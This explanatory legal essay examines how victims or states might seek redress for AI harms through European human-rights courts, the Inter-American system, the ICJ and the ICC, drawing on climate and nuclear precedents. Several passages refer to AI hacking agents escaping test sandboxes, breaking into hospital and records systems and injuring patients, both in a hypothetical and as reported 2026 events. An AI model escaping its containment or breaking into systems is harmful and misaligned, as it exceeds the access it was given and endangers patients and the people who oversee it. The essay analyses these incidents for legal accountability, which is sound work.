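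The European Court of Human Rights enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among the 46 members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. Applying is free, but the court rejects most applications without considering whether the state did anything wrong.

| Step | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Victim status | The state's act or failure must affect the applicant personally. She cannot sue simply on behalf of the public. |
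| National remedies | She must first go through the national courts, then apply within four months of the final decision. |
| Jurisdiction | The state must have had authority over her, which usually means that she was on its territory. |
| Positive obligation | One of her Convention rights must have required the state to act against the danger. |
| Breach | The state must have done less than the right required. Judges allow governments some latitude, called the margin of appreciation. |
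| Supervision | The Committee of Ministers, made up of government representatives, checks whether a losing state complies. |

### The Swiss climate case

Climate litigation is the closest precedent for a claim about a danger that threatens everybody. In 2016 a group of older Swiss women asked their government to do more about climate change, because heatwaves are especially dangerous to older women. The Swiss courts refused to consider their arguments. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private and family life. It also held unanimously that Switzerland had denied the women's association access to a court.

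The applicants were four women and the association, which had more than 2,000 members with an average age of 73. The court refused to treat the four women as victims. A person who complains about a state's climate policy must show that she is intensely exposed to the effects of climate change and has a pressing need for individual protection. The judges accepted that heatwaves had reduced the women's quality of life. But none of the women had a critical medical condition that available precautions could not relieve, and belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough.

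The association succeeded because the judges created a separate test for organisations in climate cases. An association must be lawfully established, have defending human rights against climate threats as one of its purposes, and be genuinely able to represent the people affected. It does not have to prove that any member would qualify as a victim. The court reasoned that people whom climate change will harm later may have no way to be heard except through collective action.

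Judge Tim Eicke, the only dissenter, agreed that climate change was urgent but thought the majority had created a right with no basis in the Convention. The women won through their association a case they could not bring as individuals, which is odd, but if the court had rejected the association too, no one could have challenged the Swiss policy in Strasbourg.

The court required each state to set a date for carbon neutrality, quantify the emissions it will allow until then, adopt intermediate targets, show that it is meeting them and keep them up to date. States can largely choose their methods but have little latitude over the goal. Switzerland cut its emissions by about 11% between 1990 and 2020, short of its 20% target. It had no binding targets for 2025 to 2030 and no carbon budget (a limit on its total future emissions). The court awarded the association €80,000 in costs but ordered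 no specific climate measures.

### What Switzerland did after losing

Two months later the lower house of the Swiss parliament voted 111–72 to dismiss the ruling, according to The Daily Climate's *Swiss parliament dismisses climate ruling favoring older women*. In August 2024 the government said it already met the judgment's requirements. It paid the costs on time and pointed to new climate laws, but International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* noted that the main ones predated the judgment. In March 2025 the Committee of Ministers accepted that these laws had closed some of the gaps but still wanted proof that Swiss policy rested on a quantified limit, according to the Council of Europe's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025).

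The committee later invited Switzerland to consider an independent climate council. The government refused on 30 September 2026, according to *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (2026) by Boillet and Blattner, who saw a pattern of resistance and had both contributed to outside submissions in the case. On 4 December the committee found that Switzerland risked missing its 2030 target, according to Südostschweiz's *Europarat verlangt von der Schweiz mehr Einsatz beim Klimaschutz*. It declined to close the case and will return to it by December 2027, Blick's *Aînées pour le climat* (2026) reported. Greenpeace Switzerland and the association said in a joint statement, *Switzerland still failing to comply with landmark climate judgment* (2026), that the committee had clearly found that Switzerland had failed to meet its obligations. That goes further than the press reports of the decision, which mention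 a risk and a request for more information.

The committee can schedule more meetings, adopt resolutions and refer questions back to the court, as UK Human Rights Blog's *More fallout from the Strasbourg Court’s climate change judgment* (2025) explained. It cannot fine a state. In 2022 it referred Turkey back to the court for refusing to release the philanthropist Osman Kavala. The court ruled against Turkey again, but Turkey kept him in prison.

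### Urgenda and the power of national courts

A national court can give its government a more precise order. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court required the Netherlands to cut greenhouse-gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The environmental foundation Urgenda had sued on behalf of Dutch residents. The judges based the order on Article 8 of the same European Convention and on Article 2, the right to life. The government closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam early and narrowly reached the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions.

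The Dutch judges could do this because the Dutch constitution lets courts apply treaties directly, and because Dutch law allows foundations to sue in the public interest. They could also take a figure from international climate reports, which had given a range of 25% to 40% for emissions cuts by developed countries, and they chose 25%. No comparable figure exists for AI safety. A judge could more easily order a government to carry out a specific task, such as inspecting laboratories that test hacking agents.

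### When the harm crosses a border

On the day of the Swiss judgment, the Strasbourg court unanimously rejected *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*. Six young Portuguese people, alarmed by the deadly forest fires of 2017, had complained that 33 states were doing too little about climate change. The court held that the 32 foreign states had no jurisdiction over the applicants. Controlling the factories on its territory does not give a state authority over everyone their emissions affect.

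Portugal did have jurisdiction, but the applicants had not sued there first. They could have brought a popular action based on the country's constitutional right to a healthy environment. Any Portuguese campaign about AI would also have to start in the country's own courts.

Other human-rights bodies take a broader view of jurisdiction. In *Sacchi v. Argentina* (2021), sixteen children, including Greta Thunberg, complained to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child about the emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The committee accepted that a state can be responsible for children abroad if it controls the source of the emissions and the harm is foreseeable. It also accepted that the children were victims, but rejected their complaints because they had not tried the national courts.

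The committee took this approach to jurisdiction from a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against many Latin American and Caribbean states. In July 2025 the court issued another advisory opinion, on climate change, requested by Chile and Colombia. The court said states must regulate and supervise companies, and make them assess their effects on the climate and disclose their emissions. It also concluded, by a narrow majority, that international law absolutely prohibits conduct that could irreversibly damage the balance of the global ecosystem. A lawyer could cite the opinion by analogy to argue that states must supervise developers whose mistakes could be irreversible. But the opinion does not order anyone to do anything, and the court based it on extensive climate science.

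### Facial recognition in the Moscow metro

The Strasbourg court has dealt more directly with states' own use of AI. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a political prisoner. The police found pictures of his protest online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration.

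In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The judges inferred that they had used it from how quickly they identified him and from the government's failure to offer another explanation. That approach could help other claimants when a state keeps no records of its AI systems.

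The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages, but by then the Council of Europe had expelled Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. Russia must still carry out judgments about earlier events, according to the Council of Europe's *Implementing ECHR rulings* (2026), but it refuses. The case is also a weak precedent against developers. The police themselves violated Glukhin's rights, so the court did not have to decide how far a state must restrain a private company.

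### Testing a claim about AI risk

The Portuguese patients would easily meet several of the Strasbourg requirements. They were in Portugal, and because they have already been injured, they would not face the especially high threshold for people who fear future climate harm. They could rely on Article 8, which covers health and medical privacy. In *I v. Finland* (2008), the court held Finland responsible because a public hospital had not properly protected a nurse's medical records from her colleagues. Patients who nearly died could also invoke Article 2. All the patients would have to sue in Portugal first.

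It would be harder to show that Portugal had breached its obligations. Portugal has no control over a laboratory in California, and the Convention does not impose an impossible burden on governments. The patients would therefore have to base their complaint on something Portugal does control, such as its supervision of firms that store medical records. They would have a good case if inspectors had known about the firm's poor security and done nothing. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court found a violation of the right to life because experts had warned the authorities two years before methane exploded at an Istanbul rubbish dump and killed 39 people. Portugal would probably win if it had enforced reasonable security rules.

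A campaign group that wanted Portugal to act against superintelligence would struggle to establish standing. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), about toxic waste that criminals dumped and burned near Naples for decades, the court declined to extend the Swiss association's special treatment to environmental groups. The AI campaigners could reply that their subject is more like climate change than local pollution, since the danger is global, perhaps irreversible, and greatest for people who cannot yet vote. This argument is reasonable, but the judges in the Swiss case also relied on international commitments and a scientific consensus that AI policy lacks.

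The campaigners would then have to show that the danger is likely and near enough. Article 2 requires a "real and imminent" risk to life. In the Swiss case, the court said the threat must be "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable", and reasonably close in place and time. The court rejected a comparable claim in *Athanassoglou v. Switzerland* (2000), brought by people who lived near a nuclear power station and had challenged its licence. It held by 12 votes to 5 that they had not shown a serious, specific and imminent danger to themselves, so the Convention did not entitle them to a court hearing. The majority added that each state should decide democratically how to regulate nuclear power.

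Later cases are more favourable to the campaigners. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch judges held that a danger can be immediate even if it will take decades to materialise, provided it directly threatens the people concerned. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Strasbourg court did not require residents to prove that the waste had caused a particular illness, and held that scientific uncertainty did not excuse the authorities' inaction. But the waste was already in the ground, whereas the campaigners would rely on predictions that experts dispute.

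A narrower claim, about AI agents breaking into hospital systems, would be more promising. Agents have already broken into several organisations' systems, and security experts can test whether a particular hospital is vulnerable. A patient who depends on that hospital's equipment could show a personal risk much more convincingly than someone who fears the end of humanity.

A state with a duty to act must regulate a dangerous activity in proportion to its risk. The Strasbourg court expects the state to set rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision, and to enforce them. The state must also ensure that the public gets the information it needs to assess the danger. Keeping incident reports confidential, as California does, might therefore be hard to defend in Europe if it concealed a serious risk to particular people. But the court does not prescribe the exact rules, and a European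 government could cite the EU's AI Act in its defence.

That defence would be strong for an EU country, since the Act leaves general-purpose models to the European Commission. The EU has not joined the Convention, so nobody can bring a complaint against the Commission to the Strasbourg court. Britain is in a different position because it is outside the EU and home to Google DeepMind. If Britain ignored warnings about dangerous tests in London and an escaped AI agent injured a patient in Manchester, the patient could argue that the government should have controlled the laboratory. A patient in Lisbon would probably lose the same case on jurisdiction, as the applicants did in *Duarte Agostinho*.

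Delay would be a problem even for a good claim. The Swiss women waited more than seven years from their first request to the judgment. An AI case that took as long would probably be decided after several generations of models had been replaced.

### Complaints against the United States

The United States is the country best able to control developers in California, but it is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights therefore cannot hear a complaint against it, even from a European victim. The United States has also not accepted most other international complaint procedures.

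| Body | Complaint against Portugal | Complaint against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Yes | No |
| UN Human Rights Committee | Yes | No; it has not accepted the complaints procedure |
| UN Committee on the Rights of the Child | Yes | No; it has not ratified the children's convention |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | No | No; it has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights |
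| Inter-American Commission on Human Rights | No | Yes, but the result is a recommendation |

The Inter-American Commission in Washington can hear complaints against the United States because the country belongs to the Organization of American States. The Commission applies the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man (1948), which the US government does not consider binding. It can investigate, hold hearings, request urgent protective measures and publish its findings.

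In *Jessica Lenahan v. United States* (2011), the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights applied a duty that American courts had refused to recognise, which was to protect people from private violence. Lenahan repeatedly asked the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, to enforce a restraining order after her estranged husband took their three daughters. The police did little, and the girls were found shot dead that night. The US Supreme Court held in 2005 that she had no constitutional right to have the police enforce the order. Six years later, the Commission found that the United States had failed to protect her and her daughters. It recommended compensation and legal reforms but could not make the government pay.

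The Commission is also slow and cautious about industrial harm. In 2005 Inuit petitioners complained that American emissions were destroying their way of life in the Arctic. The Commission declined to process the petition, although it later held a hearing on the subject. Also in 2005, residents of Mossville, Louisiana, complained that the government had let nearby chemical plants pollute their community. The Commission took five years to decide that it could examine their case.

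The Portuguese patients could petition the Commission, but normally only after trying the American courts. They would have to show that the United States was responsible for people injured abroad, probably by citing the Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion on cross-border harm, and that American officials should have prevented the attack. The second point would be easier to show if the developer had reported the earlier escape to a public authority. The law did not require a report, but the patients could argue that this gap was itself a failure to protect them. A favourable decision would bring useful publicity and perhaps a hearing in Washington, but no enforceable award.

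### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed on the first day. By October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed, but only the EU had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe says the treaty will take effect about three months after five parties, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU is not a Council of Europe member and acted for its member countries, so those three members will probably have to be non-EU countries, such as Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine.

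The treaty requires states to protect privacy, equality, transparency and accountability when people develop and use AI. They must assess risks to human rights, consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban, and provide effective remedies. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each state may choose between applying the treaty's main obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" consistent with its purpose. Negotiators accepted this choice partly because the United States and some other governments opposed binding rules for the private sector.

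Norway chose to apply the main obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would use the AI Act to apply them to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. A developer testing an unreleased model in California might therefore fall outside both the Act and the EU's commitment.

The treaty's research exemption is narrower than the AI Act's because it does not cover tests that have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Testing a hacking agent behind an unreliable barrier plausibly has that potential, even if the developer never sells the model. If the United States ratified the treaty, it would have to address the risks of such tests, but it could still choose its own measures for private companies.

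The patients could not bring a complaint under the treaty to an international body. States must let people complain to national authorities, but their only international duties are to report to a conference of the parties and try to settle disputes by negotiation. The treaty could still help a claimant in Strasbourg, because the court often interprets the European Convention in light of other treaties, sometimes including ones the respondent state has not ratified. The narrower research exemption would be useful in a case against Britain, because Britain has signed the treaty and could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen dangerous tests.

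## Disputes between states at the International Court of Justice

Portugal's government could try to hold the United States responsible for the attack at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the UN's main court. Its 15 judges handle two kinds of proceedings, and a company cannot be a party to either. In contentious cases, they decide legal disputes between states, and their judgments bind the parties. In advisory proceedings, they give non-binding answers to legal questions from the UN General Assembly and other authorised UN bodies.

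### Consent to jurisdiction

The ICJ can decide a case against a state only if that state has consented. A state can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by joining a treaty that sends disputes to the court, or by making a general declaration that accepts jurisdiction over disputes with any other state that has made one. It can also consent after another state has filed a case, as Albania did in 1947 in a dispute with Britain.

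Portugal and Britain have made general declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its own in 1985, after the judges decided they could hear Nicaragua's case against the country.

### The Marshall Islands cases

Even when both states consent, the court can hear a case only if they have a legal dispute. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country where the United States tested nuclear weapons from 1946 to 1958, lost on this point when it tried to bring a case about a global danger. In April 2014 it filed applications against all nine states it believed had nuclear weapons, accusing them of breaking a duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The duty comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and, the Marshall Islands argued, from customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding.

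Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands invited the other six states, including the United States, to consent, but none did. The court dismissed the remaining three cases in October 2016 without considering whether the three states had broken the duty to negotiate.

In *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the Marshall Islands' case against the United Kingdom, the ICJ majority held that a dispute exists only if the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the applicant positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands had to show that this condition was met on the date it filed the case. The majority rejected all its evidence.

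| Evidence of a dispute with Britain | Why the majority rejected it |
|---|---|
| A speech at the UN in September 2013 urging nuclear states to do more | It encouraged them but accused nobody of breaking the law |
| A speech in Mexico in February 2014 saying that nuclear states were failing in their legal duties | Britain was not there, and the speech did not say what Britain had done wrong |
| The court application and the arguments that followed | A dispute must exist before a state files its case |
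| Opposing votes on UN disarmament resolutions | A resolution contains many proposals, and a vote does not show a state's view of each |
| Britain's renewal of its nuclear weapons | The Marshall Islands had not made a specific complaint about it beforehand |

The judges split 8–8 on whether the Marshall Islands had a dispute with Britain, and President Ronny Abraham broke the tie with his casting vote. They then held by 9 votes to 7 that the case could not continue. They also found no dispute with India or Pakistan, by 9 votes to 7 in each case (Wayman, 2016, *UN Court Rejects Marshall Islands’ Nuclear Disarmament Cases*).

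*Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Yusuf* objected that the majority had introduced a subjective test of awareness, contrary to the court's earlier decisions. The legal scholar Alvarez-Jimenez wrote in *The International Law Gaze* that the court had "bowed to nuclear weapons States". The test is hard to justify when both sides have publicly defended opposite positions for years, but it is easy to pass. The Marshall Islands admitted that it had never raised the matter directly with Britain, even when senior British officials visited. A letter describing Britain's conduct and the rule it broke, followed by a refusal or a long silence, would probably have been enough.

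A letter would not have overcome Britain's other objections, which the majority did not rule on. One was that the court could not judge Britain unless the other nuclear states were also parties to the case. *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari* says the court should have ruled on further objections, including this one. Any government sued for taking part in an AI race would probably raise the same objection, since it could say its own restraint would achieve little while its rivals continued.

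In 2017 Britain changed its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction to exclude most claims about nuclear weapons and to require six months' written notice of any claim. Britain can amend the declaration with immediate effect, so a state that gave notice of a claim about AI would give Britain six months to exclude such claims.

### Attribution

The applicant must then identify something that the respondent state itself did or failed to do. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the court set a demanding test for attributing private conduct to a state. The United States had financed, armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for that support, but not for the contras' own abuses, because it did not have "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them.

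American support for AI developers falls far short of this. Government contracts, export policy and voluntary safety commitments do not amount to control over a particular hacking test. The conclusion would be different if an intelligence agency had instructed the developer to break into the Portuguese firm or had run the agent itself.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

If the attack does not count as an act of the United States, Portugal can still rely on the duty of due diligence, which comes from three older cases.

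In *Trail Smelter*, fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia damaged crops and trees in the state of Washington. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that a state may not permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. Canada had to pay compensation, and the tribunal set limits on the smelter's emissions. The tribunal could regulate a private company in such detail only because both governments had given it that power.

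*Corfu Channel* (1949) arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946 and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ did not find out who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. It also let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Britain could not investigate on Albanian soil. Portugal would need the same concession, since the agent's logs are in California.

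In *Pulp Mills* (2010) Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised a Finnish company's mill on the river between them. The court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment, and must supervise private operators as well as public ones. It must also require an environmental assessment before a project that may cause significant harm across a border. The court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina in time, but that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution. It considered its declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy, and the mill stayed open.

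Due diligence is a duty to make an adequate effort, so a state can comply and still fail to prevent the harm. How much it must do depends on the danger, on what it knew or should have known, and on its resources. The United States would have to do more than a poor country with no AI laboratories. The precedents leave two gaps. First, Albania knew about the mines, but a government may not know about an unreported test. Second, the detailed duties in *Pulp Mills* developed in environmental law, and it is uncertain whether they extend to computer intrusions, where the United States has been reluctant to accept a binding duty of due diligence.

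### Causation and reparation

Proving a breach does not guarantee compensation. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the court held that Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had acted. To win compensation, a state that complains of weak AI regulation would likewise have to show that better rules would have stopped the particular attack.

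If the applicant proves causation, the court can order compensation, restoration of what was lost or a guarantee that the breach will not happen again. States owe some duties to all other states, such as certain obligations under the climate treaties. Any state may demand an end to a breach of these duties, but an uninjured state cannot claim reparation for itself, as Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* noted. No treaty clearly creates a duty of this kind for AI.

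### Nicaragua's unpaid judgment

A state can win its case and still receive no compensation, as Nicaragua did against the United States. The United States stopped taking part after the court ruled in 1984 that it had jurisdiction. In June 1986 the court found that the United States had violated the bans on using force and intervening in another state's affairs, partly by mining Nicaraguan harbours, and held by 12 votes to 3 that it owed Nicaragua compensation.

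Under the UN Charter, a state that wins a judgment can ask the Security Council to enforce it. Nicaragua did so, and in October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. The General Assembly urged the United States to comply, without effect. The United States never paid compensation, and Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991 under a new government that wanted better relations with Washington.

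Some less powerful states do pay the compensation the court orders. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its part in a war there, and Uganda began paying in instalments that year. But most frontier developers are in a country that can veto any attempt by the UN Security Council to enforce the court's judgments.

### Portugal v. United States

Portugal's case against the United States would fail at the first step, jurisdiction. The United States had no declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction when the Marshall Islands sued, as Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* explained, and it has not made one since. The Convention on Cybercrime would not help, because it sends a dispute to the ICJ only if the states concerned agree. Portugal could file an application and invite the United States to consent,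 but the United States would probably not respond.

If the United States agreed, Portugal could establish a dispute by sending a detailed protest before it filed. It could not attribute the attack to the United States, so it would have to rely on due diligence, and the date of the attack would matter. Before July 2026, American officials could plausibly say that they did not expect AI agents to escape from tests. After OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had admitted break-ins, that defence would be much weaker, even if the officials knew nothing about this particular laboratory.

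The United States would reply that it could choose its own precautions and had obtained voluntary commitments from developers. Portugal could answer that no federal rule required the company to isolate its tests or report the earlier escape. Portugal's argument has merit, and causation is less of a problem than in the Serbian case because a simple rule might have worked. If the law had required an independent inspection after the first escape, the inspector could have found the second route onto the internet.

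Another obstacle is that the patients and the records firm would normally have to try the American courts before Portugal could claim on their behalf. Portugal could avoid this requirement when claiming for its own losses, such as those at public hospitals.

The two governments could also agree to arbitration, as in *Trail Smelter*. The United States brought the complaint in that case, so it would be awkward for it to deny the principle now, but it would still have to consent. If the developer were Google DeepMind and the test took place in London, Portugal would have a better chance against Britain, because both countries have accepted the court's jurisdiction.

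### The opinions on nuclear weapons and climate change

The court can give an advisory opinion without the consent of any particular state. It can refuse if answering would settle a dispute between two states without their consent, but a question about every state's duties would avoid this problem. The two best precedents concern dangers to the whole world.

| | Nuclear weapons (1996) | Climate change (2025) |
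|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The General Assembly, after a campaign by peace groups, doctors and lawyers | The General Assembly, at the request of Vanuatu and many other states, after a campaign by Pacific students |
| Vote on the request | 78–43, with 38 abstentions | Adopted without a vote |
| Time from request to opinion | Nearly 19 months | Nearly 28 months |
| Main answer | Using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but the court could not decide about a state whose survival was at stake | States must take stringent care to prevent significant harm to the climate |
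| Private companies | No specific answer | A state may be responsible if it fails to regulate their emissions |
| What followed | Yearly resolutions and, in 2017, a treaty banning the weapons, which no nuclear state has joined | A resolution calling on all states to comply, which the United States opposed |

The climate opinion is more useful for AI because the court explained how a state can be responsible for private companies. According to the passage in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, a state can breach its obligations by failing to take "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit emissions, even if the emissions themselves do not count as the state's act. The court was unanimous. The request for the opinion had 132 state co-sponsors, according to Le Moli's *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability* (2026), and IISD's *Summary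 report, 23 July 2025* (2025) described record participation by states and organisations.

It is too early to say whether the opinion will reduce emissions. In May 2026 the General Assembly backed it by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions (allAfrica, 2026). Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States were among the states voting against it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that governments had recently been retreating from their climate commitments. The nuclear opinion is a more discouraging precedent. The judges agreed unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations and conclude them, but 30 years later the nuclear states have not done so. Still, the nuclear opinion gave the Marshall Islands a legal argument it might not otherwise have had.

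### A question the General Assembly could ask about AI

The General Assembly can put any legal question to the court. A specialised UN agency can ask only about matters within its own work, and in 1996 the court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons for that reason. The Assembly is also a better choice because no state has a veto there. Its 1994 vote to ask the court about nuclear weapons passed although fewer than half of the UN's members supported it.

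A request could read as follows:

> (a) What are the obligations of states under international law to ensure that companies under their jurisdiction or control do not cause significant harm to other states or their people when they develop, test or use artificial intelligence, including catastrophic harm that has no precedent and whose probability experts dispute?
>
> (b) What are the legal consequences for a state that breaches these obligations by failing to regulate such companies?

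The word "test" matters because the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. The reference to companies would make it harder for the judges to discuss only governments' own use of AI. However, the court can reshape a question, and Papadaki (2026) recounted Yusuf's complaint that his colleagues did this in the climate case, where the Assembly had wanted to know about harm done by certain states to more vulnerable ones. The judges might likewise avoid saying anything that pointed to the United States or China.

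### The likely answer

The court would very probably say that existing law applies to AI. In 1996 it applied the ordinary rules on the use of force and the conduct of war to nuclear weapons, which did not exist when states developed many of those rules. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle.

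The court would find escaped agents easier to deal with than superintelligence, because further escapes are now foreseeable. The judges could say that states must warn other states of a serious threat and require developers to assess dangerous tests, isolate them and report escapes. They might still disagree about whether a computer intrusion that injures nobody is significant harm.

Catastrophic risk is more difficult because there is no past disaster to learn from. Tran (2026) observed in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that experts dispute how likely such a disaster is and how it would happen, although its consequences would exceed any one state's capacity to respond. Legal authorities offer some support for a duty to act anyway. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, defined the risk of significant cross-border harm to include "a low probability of causing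 disastrous transboundary harm". In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that due diligence requires precautions if there are plausible signs of danger, even when scientific evidence is insufficient. Public warnings by the heads of several AI companies are at least plausible signs of danger.

These authorities have limits. The commission's articles cover only harm through physical consequences, which might include a sabotaged power station but perhaps not large-scale deception. The court held in *Pulp Mills* that a complaining state must still prove its case when it invokes precaution. The climate judges also had decades of scientific assessments, so the court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, was not taking sides in a scientific dispute when he called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions", as Global Issues' *Climate Change An Existential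 Threat To Humanity, Urges Action* (2025) reported.

Due diligence would therefore most likely cover unprecedented AI risks but require only investigation, supervision and precautions in proportion to the evidence. A state that ignored the danger completely would be in breach. The judges would be unlikely to say what probability of catastrophe is acceptable or to declare developing superintelligence illegal.

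On the second question, the judges would probably repeat the usual rules on stopping a breach and paying compensation. They could not easily divide responsibility for a future catastrophe among states. Even for climate change, where scientists can measure each state's emissions, Judge Georg Nolte warned that science cannot determine the extent of wrongfulness, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

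Such an opinion could still influence policy. A national judge could use it to interpret a government's duty of care, and a parliament could cite it to support licensing or inspection. The United States could ignore it, but would find it harder to argue that due diligence for AI is purely voluntary.

### UN initiatives so far

No state appears to have proposed asking the ICJ about AI. In September 2026, Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate the technology. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and asked the countries that host its development to agree on red lines, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). A week later he wrote to states and frontier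 developers, according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

The General Assembly has concentrated on discussion and research. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July, where Secretary-General António Guterres called for worldwide controls, according to Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). In November an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the dialogue and a new international scientific panel on AI, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The panel could eventually matter more to the court than the dialogue, because if its members agreed on which dangers are serious and which precautions work, the judges would have some of the evidence they now lack.

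A request would need a sponsor like Vanuatu, with much to lose from the danger and little stake in the industry. Many states might qualify. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) pointed out that more than a hundred take part in none of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, but also that many people in developing countries worry more about being left behind than about misuse. To win these countries' votes, a sponsor might have to add a question about access to AI. The court would then have to consider a duty to share the technology as well as a duty to restrain it.

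## Criminal prosecution of executives and companies

The ICJ can order a state to pay for harm but cannot punish anyone. The International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague, can imprison people, including company executives. Its rules make a case about a careless AI laboratory almost impossible, so most prosecutors who might be able to bring one work in national courts.

### What the International Criminal Court requires

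The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), limits the court to four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The court can try only individuals, so it could try someone who works at OpenAI but not OpenAI itself.

The crime must also have taken place on a member state's territory, or the accused must be a member state's national, unless the UN Security Council refers the matter. The court can therefore have jurisdiction over American executives even though the United States is not a member. In 2018 the judges held that they could examine the expulsion of the Rohingya from Myanmar, another non-member, because part of the crime happened in Bangladesh, which is a member. They would probably treat an attack launched from California against people in Portugal, also a member, the same way.

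The court leaves a case to national authorities that are genuinely dealing with it. It can act if they are unwilling or unable to do so, or if no country has opened a case. The crime must also be grave enough to justify the court's attention.

Finally, the prosecutor must normally prove intent and knowledge. The defendant must have meant to cause the result, or have been aware that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. In 2009, the judges in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba said that foreseeing a risk and accepting it is not enough. An executive who puts the chance of AI going very badly at 25%, as Amodei does, and trains the next model anyway would not have the required intent and knowledge.

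### Why careless development is not an international crime

Each of the four crimes has a further element that an accident lacks.

| Crime | What the prosecutor must prove besides the harm | Why the Portuguese attack falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide | An intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group | Nobody was trying to destroy a group |
| Crimes against humanity | A widespread or systematic attack on civilians, as part of a state's or organisation's policy | The developer had no policy of attacking anyone |
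| War crimes | A connection with an armed conflict | There was no war |
| Aggression | A leader's use of a state's armed force in manifest violation of the UN Charter | The developer's executives do not direct a state's forces |

Even if an escaped agent killed a million people, the deaths would still fit none of the four crimes if nobody had intended them. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026) considers an AI system that starts an attack on its own and sees limited scope for holding individuals responsible. Executives would not be liable as superiors either, because that rule applies to people who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and here no subordinate has committed one.

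Member states of the International Criminal Court could add a crime based on recklessness to its statute. In 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding ecocide, which would cover wanton acts that someone knows are likely to severely damage the environment. A similar crime for AI would need broad support, and members that rejected it could keep their nationals and territory exempt.

### Supplying a system used for atrocities

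The law is stricter with an executive who sells an AI system to a government that he knows is using it to find and kill members of a minority. The government is then committing an international crime, and the executive may be an accomplice.

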